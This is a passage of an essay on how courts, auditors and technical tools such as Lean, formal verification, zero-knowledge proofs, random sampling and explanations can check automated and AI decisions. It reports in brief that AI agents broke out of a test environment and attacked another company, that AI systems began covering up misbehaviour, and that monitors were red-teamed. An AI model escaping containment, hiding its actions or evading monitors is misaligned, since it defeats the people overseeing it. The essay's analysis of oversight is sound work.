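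Carney explains how the checks failed. The government manipulated the tribunal process to avoid accountability, and the ombudsman didn't examine whether the scheme was legal. Parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert advice to discover the legal flaw. Ministers deflected a social media campaign against the debts. The scheme ended only when the Federal Court found it unlawful in a case brought by one recipient. Compensation took much longer, and the court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026.

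Officials could have checked Robodebt's debts without a new technical tool, by comparing a few hundred with payslips, but they were under pressure to deliver savings. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, of which only two deal directly with automated decision-making. One would have departments explain their automated systems in plain language and open the algorithms to independent experts. The other proposes a body to monitor and audit such systems, which the government promised only to consider, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Many of the others concern ordinary administration, such as including legal advice with new policy proposals and publishing the tribunal's important decisions on social security.

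Robodebt's end shows one way automation can help courts. The debts shared the same defect, so a single case could bring down the whole scheme. If caseworkers had made half a million unrelated mistakes, claimants would have had to challenge them one by one.

That advantage disappears if a system's errors have no common cause. Carney imagines two variations on Robodebt, one just as inaccurate but legal and the other using a sophisticated machine learning model. He doubts that the institutions of the time would have ended either without a change of government.

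### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay a whole year's childcare allowance because of small mistakes. A parliamentary committee investigated and, in its December 2020 report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), faulted the government, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts.

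Here too, people inside the system knew of the problem. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of about 230 parents, and a lawyer at the tax administration advised it to compensate them. But the country's highest administrative court kept accepting the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. A tool for checking calculations would not have helped these parents, because officials were applying the rule as they and the judges understood it.

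An algorithm did contribute to the harm. The tax administration used a model to flag risky applications, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Software that compared risk scores by nationality could have exposed the problem, but so could anyone able to read the list of inputs.

Carney draws on research by Maarten Bouwmeester on why legal and political checks have failed in similar schemes in several countries. The causes include secrecy about the systems, political pressure for strict welfare conditions, complicated appeals and a lack of legal aid. Most of these would remain even if officials had better software.

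Neither scandal gives much support to the necessity claim, because the institutions failed to act on things they already knew or could easily have discovered. But this is not reassuring, because institutions that can let a simple averaging error continue for years may do no better with a system whose errors are harder to see.

### How an AI system differs from an agency

The main objection to the administrative-law comparison is that agencies consist of people. A court or parliamentary committee can question officials under oath and compare their answers with what they wrote at the time. Officials also have consciences and colleagues to consult, and they sometimes object or leak documents. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, but the reasons it states may not be the ones that led to its answer. In that case, a rule like the one that holds agencies to their original reasons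 would do little good.

Agencies also work slowly enough for people to supervise them. Drafting a rule and collecting comments can take months, which gives opponents time to go to court. An AI system might make hundreds of thousands of decisions in that time, and judges can take a hard look at the rule it applies but not at every case.

Appeals can correct more errors when the errors share a cause. Suppose 6,000 of the invented agency's 10,000 errors are wrongful refusals, and a third of those claimants appeal and win. If the errors have nothing in common, the tribunal can correct only the 2,000 cases that reach it, leaving 8,000 errors. But if a single misprogrammed rule caused 3,000 of the refusals, one ruling could lead the agency to correct all 3,000, including those of people who never appealed.

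The hardest difference to overcome is that human experts have rivals. When an agency limits the use of a chemical, manufacturers and environmental groups can hire their own chemists to challenge its reasoning. Judges who know no chemistry can then ask why the agency ignored a particular study, because someone with enough expertise has pointed out the omission. If an AI system is better at a task than every available person, nobody can find the weak points in its reasoning this way, except perhaps another AI system.

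But AI systems are in some ways easier to check than officials. An auditor can rerun a program on the same case with one fact changed, which she can't do with a caseworker. Caputo thinks methods for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning could eventually give the law a better guarantee than it gets from human agencies. He also says that AI "will have to be a part of the solution", so he offers administrative law as a guide to using technical tools safely, not as a substitute for them.

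### Bringing in outside auditors

Institutions that lack expertise can also bring in an outside auditor. Legislators and AI companies are now setting up such audits, but mainly for the companies that develop the most advanced models rather than for the agencies that use AI to make decisions about people.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, and the audit requirement starts in 2028. It applies to developers of advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is less than 1% of the annual revenue of any company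 that must have an audit.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. MS Law Group says auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. This resembles hard look review because an auditor can find fault with a company without first working out how dangerous its model is. The audits also share that review's weakness, since a company could pass by following an undemanding framework, unless the auditor treats its low standards as a material gap.

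People who can't judge a model may be unable to judge its auditor either. To address this, the 2025 text of California's bill AB 1405 proposed a public register where AI auditors could enrol and a way to report auditors' misconduct. Patients rely on something similar when they check that a doctor has a licence, but a register of auditors is only useful if the conditions for joining it are strict enough.

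In September 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to go further and admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers with roughly the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before its release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. Apollo Research had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But there had just been an example of harm before release, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment during internal testing and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

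Anthropic began in October by giving this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Some other evaluators need approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

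OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. These evaluations are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results could end them.

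### Whether an auditor can do without technical tools

An auditor with access and expertise can do a lot just by reading documents and questioning staff, as auditors have always done. To review part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR read five passages that the company had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published report afterwards.

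"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He adds that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that the evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, published in August 2026, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At a minute each, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them, and six people would need nearly five. Six people could do that for a single serious incident, but not for everything a company's agents do every day.

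AI companies already use automatic monitors to watch their agents, and part of the auditor's job is to check the monitors. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Without these tests, the companies might have gone on relying on monitors with weaknesses they didn't know about. The auditors also benefited from the monitors, because they would otherwise have had to read the agents' activity themselves.

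Auditing the benefits agency would be much easier. An auditor with a few experienced caseworkers could check a random sample of claims, as the agency itself could. Random sampling is a mathematical method, so by a strict definition even this auditor would be using technical support. But sampling isn't a new tool, and if governing means knowing how decisions turn out overall, it is enough to show that premise 3 is false for ordinary claims.

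An auditor also needs records she can trust. A benefits system has no reason to hide a wrongful refusal, and the claimant has her own copy of the letter. But agents that can edit files could change the evidence of what they did. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record it as carefully as their most important security systems.

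## Checking a decision without being able to make it

Premise 4 is that technical tools can make up for what reviewers and institutions can't do. The main reason to believe it is that checking an answer can take less skill than finding one.

Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two factors of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover such factors from their product. A person can safely accept factors from a system she distrusts, because a wrong answer will fail the check.

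Computer scientists believe that this gap between checking a solution and finding one exists for many problems, but they haven't proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a precise version of this belief, about a puzzle in which the solver must choose yes or no for many items to meet a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but according to the hypothesis, the time to find one grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the hypothesis, and released the output for experts to study, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. If the disproof is right, the gap is narrower than most experts thought, though it could still be very wide.

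Only part of a decision on a benefit claim can be checked as easily as a factorisation. If the invented agency's system lists the income, rent and number of children it used, anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic, but they can't tell from it whether the claimant really has that income.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians traditionally check a new proof by having other experts read it. This can take years for a long technical paper, as the mathematician Melissa Lee explains in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Software such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can replace much of that reading.

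To use Lean, someone writes the theorem in its formal language, then a proof in which every step follows from basic axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel works properly, it will reject any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter if an unreliable AI found the proof. The reader has to trust the kernel and understand the statement of the theorem, but she doesn't have to understand the proof.

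She must still check that the author took no shortcuts. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved, and authors can also add their own axioms. Some commands hand a calculation to Lean's compiler, so she must also trust the compiler, which is a much larger program than the kernel. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including any that these shortcuts add.

OpenAI's results show how much a checker can help. In February 2026 the company published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof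 claim*. In August it released ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The release was 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, but a reader could check the formal proofs by running Lean instead of waiting for specialists.

### What Lean settled about 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, almost all produced by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

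A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step if anyone had formalised it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is concerned about the results that nobody has verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

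Even a result with a Lean proof needs some human checking, because the formal statement may not mean what mathematicians think it means. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number above 10 and below 5 is prime, because there are no such numbers. That contradiction is easy to spot, but a similar one could go unnoticed in pages of definitions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

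The proof in the accompanying paper can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) deliberately wrote a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, although the original expression is 1 there. When they asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

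Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced the proof in September. One step in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest step in the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. At another step, the paper and the code use different methods and reach different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

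They also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case. A mathematician can still check the translation of a particular statement, which is often far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes a page to state may take hundreds of pages to prove.

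Lean can't determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant. Lean had verified one of them. After the August release, Scientific American reported complaints that OpenAI's publicity left out recent work by other mathematicians that led up to one of the results. A person relying on a proof checker still has to decide which questions are worth answering and who deserves credit for the answers.

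### Proving that a program obeys a rule

Proof checkers can also check claims about software. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. If the benefits agency's form had 60 yes-or-no questions, there would be more than a billion billion ways to fill it in. A computer testing a million of them every second would need over 36,000 years to try them all.

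The agency would first state a rule formally, for example that a claimant's payment never goes up when her income rises and nothing else changes. Engineers would then describe exactly what each instruction in the program does and try to prove the rule for whole groups of claimants at once. If the program takes 40 cents off the payment for every extra dollar of income, the rule holds wherever that formula applies. The engineers would need to check separately the incomes where the formula changes. If the program breaks the rule, the attempted proof may produce a counterexample, such as a claimant who would gain $200 in benefits by earning one dollar more. If the engineers complete the proof, a small checking program can confirm it.

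A proof about a program is complete before the program runs, so it can help with decisions too fast for anyone to watch. A firm could prove that its trading program never places an order above a fixed limit, and nobody would have to watch for larger orders. The proof covers only what the engineers modelled, so a hardware fault could still cause an order above the limit.

Formal verification has required a lot of labour. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, verified the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. AI may reduce this work considerably. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model spent 88 hours finding its Navier–Stokes result and another 17 hours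 formalising and verifying it. But a government computer system is different from a mathematical proof, and somebody would still have to write down correctly what the system should do.

Checking an automated decision without being able to make it can be easy or impossible. It would be easy to state that a risk score must not depend on nationality, and to prove it for a program that never reads nationality data. The Dutch tax administration's fraud model would have failed this test. But a model could pass it and still treat foreigners worse by using their postcodes or surnames. A program that looks for blood clots on scans is harder to check. Engineers may be able to prove that a slight change in brightness won't alter its diagnosis, but they can't prove that the diagnosis is right, because nobody has a formula for what every clot looks like.

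### The same secret rule for everyone

Verifying a program doesn't show that an agency used it. Publishing the program would let people rerun their own cases, but some rules need to stay secret. If a tax authority revealed how it chooses returns to audit, people could fill in their returns to avoid being chosen. But secrecy would let officials apply one rule to their friends and another to everyone else.

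*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to show, without revealing an agency's rule, that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. The agency first makes a cryptographic commitment. Before deciding any cases, it puts its rule and a long random number through a scrambling function and publishes the result, a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the string, and the agency can't feasibly find another rule that produces the same string. If a court later orders the agency to disclose the rule, the court can check that it matches the published string.

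The agency also has to show that it followed the rule it committed to. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A sudoku shows how this is possible. The player starts with some printed clues in a 9 × 9 grid and must fill in the rest so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben that she has solved a Sudoku without showing him her solution. She secretly swaps the digits at random, so every 1 might become a 7 and every 2 a 4. Then she seals each of the 81 new digits in its own envelope. Ben chooses a row, a column, a box or the squares with printed clues, and Ana opens those envelopes. If he chose a row, he should see nine different digits. If he chose the clues, he should see that the same digit has replaced every printed 1, a different digit has replaced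 every printed 2, and so on. Because the swap was random, he learns nothing about her solution from the digits he sees.

There are 27 rows, columns and boxes, so Ben has 28 choices including the clues. If Ana has no solution, at least one of the 28 checks must fail. A single round might catch her only one time in 28, but they can repeat the game with a new swap each time. After 200 rounds, her chance of getting away with it is at most

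(27/28)^200 ≈ 0.07%

A government agency would use commitments instead of envelopes. It would prove that the rule it had committed to, applied to a claimant's data, produced the decision in her letter. She could check the proof with software, though she would have to trust the software or someone who had examined it.

Kroll and colleagues also apply their approach to the American diversity visa lottery. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming fault had drawn about 90% of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. To prevent errors and favouritism, the department could commit in advance to its program and a secret random number, then combine that number with another drawn in public, so that officials couldn't choose the winners and applicants couldn't predict them.

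These methods can show that an agency applied its rules consistently, but not that its decisions were right. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have passed, because it could average everyone's annual income in the same way. A proof about the calculation also can't show that the data were accurate. If the agency has the wrong income on file for a claimant and refuses her because of it, she will still get a valid proof that it followed the rule.

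### Checking a random sample

A statistical audit can find errors in both the rule and the data. The caseworkers who establish the correct answers should not see the system's decisions first, because those decisions might influence them.

Suppose the benefits agency audits 1,500 of its million decisions and finds 15 errors, a rate of 1%. If p is the error rate and n the number of cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

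1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/1,500) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

The true rate is therefore probably between 0.5% and 1.5%, or between 5,000 and 15,000 wrong decisions a year. If each case takes two hours to investigate, the audit needs 3,000 hours, which is less than a year's work for two of the agency's 50 reviewers. An agency with 100 million decisions could use a sample of the same size, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the sample's size. Auditing therefore works well when there are too many decisions for people to check each one.

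It is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. If the auditor checks n cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean cases, she can conclude that the rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 errors a year at the agency. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million decisions, she would need about three million clean cases, or every decision the agency makes in three years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases. The system would also have to stay the same throughout, since an audit of last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's.

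An average can also hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose 1% of claimants are blind and the system gets 10% of their claims wrong. A sample of 1,500 would include about 15 of them, and the auditor would have roughly a one-in-five chance of finding no errors in their cases. She could draw a separate, larger sample of blind claimants, but only if she suspected a problem and the agency recorded who was blind.

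### When the standard is wrong

An audit measures decisions against a standard, so it can't detect errors that the standard itself requires. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an auditor who used the courts' reading of the law at the time as the standard would have marked the all-or-nothing repayment orders as correct. If an official had let a parent keep part of the money, the auditor might have marked that decision as an error.

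People can also disagree about the standard without anyone having made a mistake. The exams regulator Ofqual, for example, could have checked whether its algorithm produced the distribution of grades it wanted. But many students thought a grade should depend on their own work rather than on their school's past results. Checking more grades could not have settled that dispute, because the two sides would have counted different grades as errors.

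### When nobody can supply the right answer

The caseworkers in the agency's audit can establish the right answer to a benefit claim, but an auditor checking a difficult scan or a research proof may need the expertise that is missing.

Suppose an AI system is wrong on 1% of difficult scans, and the best available panel of radiologists is wrong on 3%. Each scan either shows a clot or doesn't, and the panel's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. An audit that treats the panel as ground truth will find that they disagree in

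0.03 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.97 ≈ 3.9%

of cases. The AI will seem almost four times as error-prone as it is, and in about three-quarters of the disagreements the panel will be the one that is wrong. If the panel and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the audit will miss many of those mistakes and may make the AI seem better than it is.

When more opinions can't settle whether an AI read a scan correctly, another kind of scan or the patient's later health might. The auditor then doesn't need someone who can read the original scan better than the AI. Mathematicians can similarly use Lean to check a result, but only once they have a formal proof of it.

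### Outcomes that come late or never

Even when an outcome will show whether a decision was right, it may come too late to be useful. An auditor may have to wait two years to check whether Allegheny County's program correctly predicted that a child would be removed from home, and by then the county may have replaced the program. She could look for earlier signs, such as another report of neglect within three months, but a program that predicts those well may not predict removals well.

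Some decisions prevent the outcomes that would show whether they were right. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its system approves 80,000 applicants and rejects 20,000. If 5% of the approved applicants default, the bank knows it made 4,000 bad loans, but not how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the bank trains its next system only on people it approved, the new system may repeat the old one's mistaken rejections.

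The bank could find out by lending to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom the system would have rejected. If 200 repaid, it could estimate that about half of all rejected applicants would have repaid, give or take 5 percentage points. It would also have to absorb 200 defaults. A bank might accept that cost for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to see whether those considered dangerous commit crimes. The court could instead compare strict judges with lenient ones, if judges get their cases more or less by chance. That still wouldn't show what would happen with defendants whom every judge detains.

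### Answers as hard to check as to find

Some answers have no short check. A security researcher can prove that a program has a flaw by demonstrating an attack, which a less skilled engineer can repeat. But if an AI system reports that a program has no flaws, the engineer has no attack to repeat. Unless the AI also supplies a formal proof, she would have to search for flaws herself, and if she found none, that might only show that she isn't good at finding them.

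Advice about a one-off decision is often harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that the benefits agency abolish interviews, and predicts that fewer claimants will go without money they need. Officials can check its figures and look for gaps in its reasoning. But to know whether the prediction is right, they have to predict how claimants and staff will respond, the same problem the AI had to solve. They can rely less on judgement and more on evidence if they try the change in a few randomly chosen offices, but this isn't possible when a decision has to take effect everywhere at once. Researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, partly to make such questions easier to check.

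Even in mathematics, a checker can't always replace expert reading. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof runs to 1,147 pages. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until it is released, nobody outside OpenAI and the committee can check it.

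## Explanations of how a system decided

When a reviewer can't check an answer directly, she may still be able to examine the reasons for it. Laws and policies on automated decisions often require explanations. The GDPR, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some of these decisions. People who oversee AI systems want explanations too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted, among other things, more insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions.

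"Explanation" can mean four different things. Some models have rules simple enough for a person to read. For an opaque model, other software can produce an account of a decision afterwards. A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can also measure the activity inside a language model and translate part of it into words.

### Explaining one refusal

Suppose the invented benefits agency's system gives every claim a risk score and refuses claims that score 50 or more. A readable model might start each claim at 10 points, then add 20 for a missed interview and 25 for a large, unexplained bank deposit. A claimant with both would score 55 and be refused. She could check the sum, and a court could read the rule and ask whether a missed interview should count at all.

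Now suppose the agency uses an opaque model instead, and it gives her a score of 70. The agency can use feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts in the file. Its engineers first run the model on altered versions of her claim:

| Missed interview | Large deposit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 30 |
| No | Yes | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 70 |

Then they add the two facts one at a time, in each order. If the missed interview comes first, it adds 20 points and the deposit adds 40. If the deposit comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed interview adds 50. The average contributions are:

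missed interview: (20 + 50)/2 = 35

large deposit: (40 + 10)/2 = 25

They add up to the 60-point difference between her score and the score of a claim with neither problem. Mathematicians call these averages Shapley values. A popular method named SHAP estimates them rather than calculating them exactly, because a file with 20 such facts has more than a million possible combinations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes two other common ways to explain an opaque model. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have produced a different result. For example, if this claimant had attended the interview, she would have scored 20 and received her benefit. An example-based explanation shows similar cases that the model decided the same way. The counterfactual is probably more useful to her than the attribution,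 because the figures of 35 and 25 don't show that either problem alone would have left her below 50.

None of these explanations shows that the refusal was right. A caseworker knows from the attribution to look at the interview first, but she still has to phone the claimant to learn about the hospital stay.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but the explanations could have raised accuracy just by persuading people to agree with a more accurate AI. In one experiment, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% accuracy with an AI's advice and explanations. The AI alone scored 87%, so the participants would have done better still by copying it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found the same pattern across earlier studies.

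To test this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave written reasons for an answer to a logic question.

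People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more sceptical by explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

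The benefits agency could easily mistake this effect for better oversight. Suppose explanations make its 50 reviewers more likely to accept the system's decisions, so that they wrongly override 2% of correct decisions instead of 5%, and catch 57% of the errors they see instead of 60%. Their wrong overrides fall from 10,890 to 4,356, and the errors they catch fall from 1,320 to 1,254. The agency's wrong decisions for the year fall from 19,570 to 13,102, even though its reviewers catch a slightly smaller share of the system's errors.

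People can also miss errors when the model is simple enough to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw how it weighted those facts while others saw only its prediction. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from the presentation.

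Participants who saw the workings of the model that used two facts about each apartment were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely than other participants when it was right. The first experiment ended with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct these prices than people who couldn't.

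This was probably because the extra detail distracted them. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference nearly disappeared. In another experiment, participants who had to make their own estimate before seeing the model's were better at correcting its mistakes. The agency could try both remedies without explaining its model.

These experiments used crowd workers and older systems, but newer evidence is similar. Haag pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants.

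Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.05, not clearly different from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attribution, counterfactuals and examples. The average covers very different tasks, so it doesn't rule out explanations that work well in particular settings.

Vaccaro and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in their 2026 analysis of generative AI, where explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The studies differed in other ways too, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations improved how people used an AI's advice. However, the explanations had about the same effect on how often people followed the advice whether it was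 right or wrong, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped participants tell good advice from bad.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation should help a reviewer catch errors if checking it takes less work than deciding the case herself. "Refused because the payslip on page 14 shows an income of $2,400" takes a minute to check, but "Refused because of employment history (35 points)" leaves her with almost as much work as deciding the case without an explanation. If reading each explanation takes six minutes and saves her no other work, each case takes 30 minutes instead of 24, and she checks 16 cases a day instead of 20.

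A system's explanations may help people check some of its answers but not others. Software that reports a blood clot on a scan can mark the spot for a radiologist to check, but if it reports no clot, it has no spot to mark, so she still has to search the whole scan.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives some indirect support for this condition. It reanalyses two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. When people looked for deception, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little because they contained little information that people hadn't already used. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss. Its analysis measures how much information explanations add, so it doesn't directly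 show how much work they save.

Explanations are more promising when people have too many decisions to make than when the decisions are too hard for them. A caseworker who could decide any claim herself can decide more of them if the system points her to the right page. Someone with no medical training gains less from a system that marks a spot on a scan, because she doesn't know what a clot looks like. If the system simplifies its reasons until she can follow them, it may leave out details that an expert would need to find a mistake.

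A reason can be worth checking even if it had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. If the payslip shows an income above the limit, the refusal is correct, however the system arrived at it. But if the agency wants to know whether the system treats foreigners worse, or what it will do with next year's claims, it needs to know what drives the system's decisions, which a good argument for one decision may not reveal.

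### Explanations that don't match the system

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its decision. Faithfulness is hard to guarantee when separate software produces the explanation afterwards.

Suppose the agency summarises its opaque model as a short list of rules that match 95% of the model's million decisions. All 10,000 of the model's errors could be among the 50,000 decisions that the rules don't match. Officials could then read the rules, find them sensible and learn nothing about the wrong decisions.

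Feature attribution also depends on which comparison the agency chooses. The earlier calculation compared the refused claimant with someone who had attended the interview and had no large deposit. If the agency instead compares her with someone who also missed the interview, the starting score is 30, and the deposit accounts for all of the remaining 40 points. Both calculations are correct, but the second hides the effect of the interview. An agency that expected complaints about its interviews would have a reason to prefer the second calculation.

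Developers may also mislead people deliberately. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows that a developer can alter a model so that common explanation methods give very different results while its accuracy barely changes. A developer could use this to hide a bias from a regulator.

If an agency tells a claimant that attending the interview would have reversed a refusal, an auditor can test this by rerunning the case with that fact changed. The auditor doesn't need to understand the model, but needs access to the system the agency actually uses. If the explanation for one claimant passes this test, that doesn't show that the agency's other explanations are accurate.

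### Using a model that people can read

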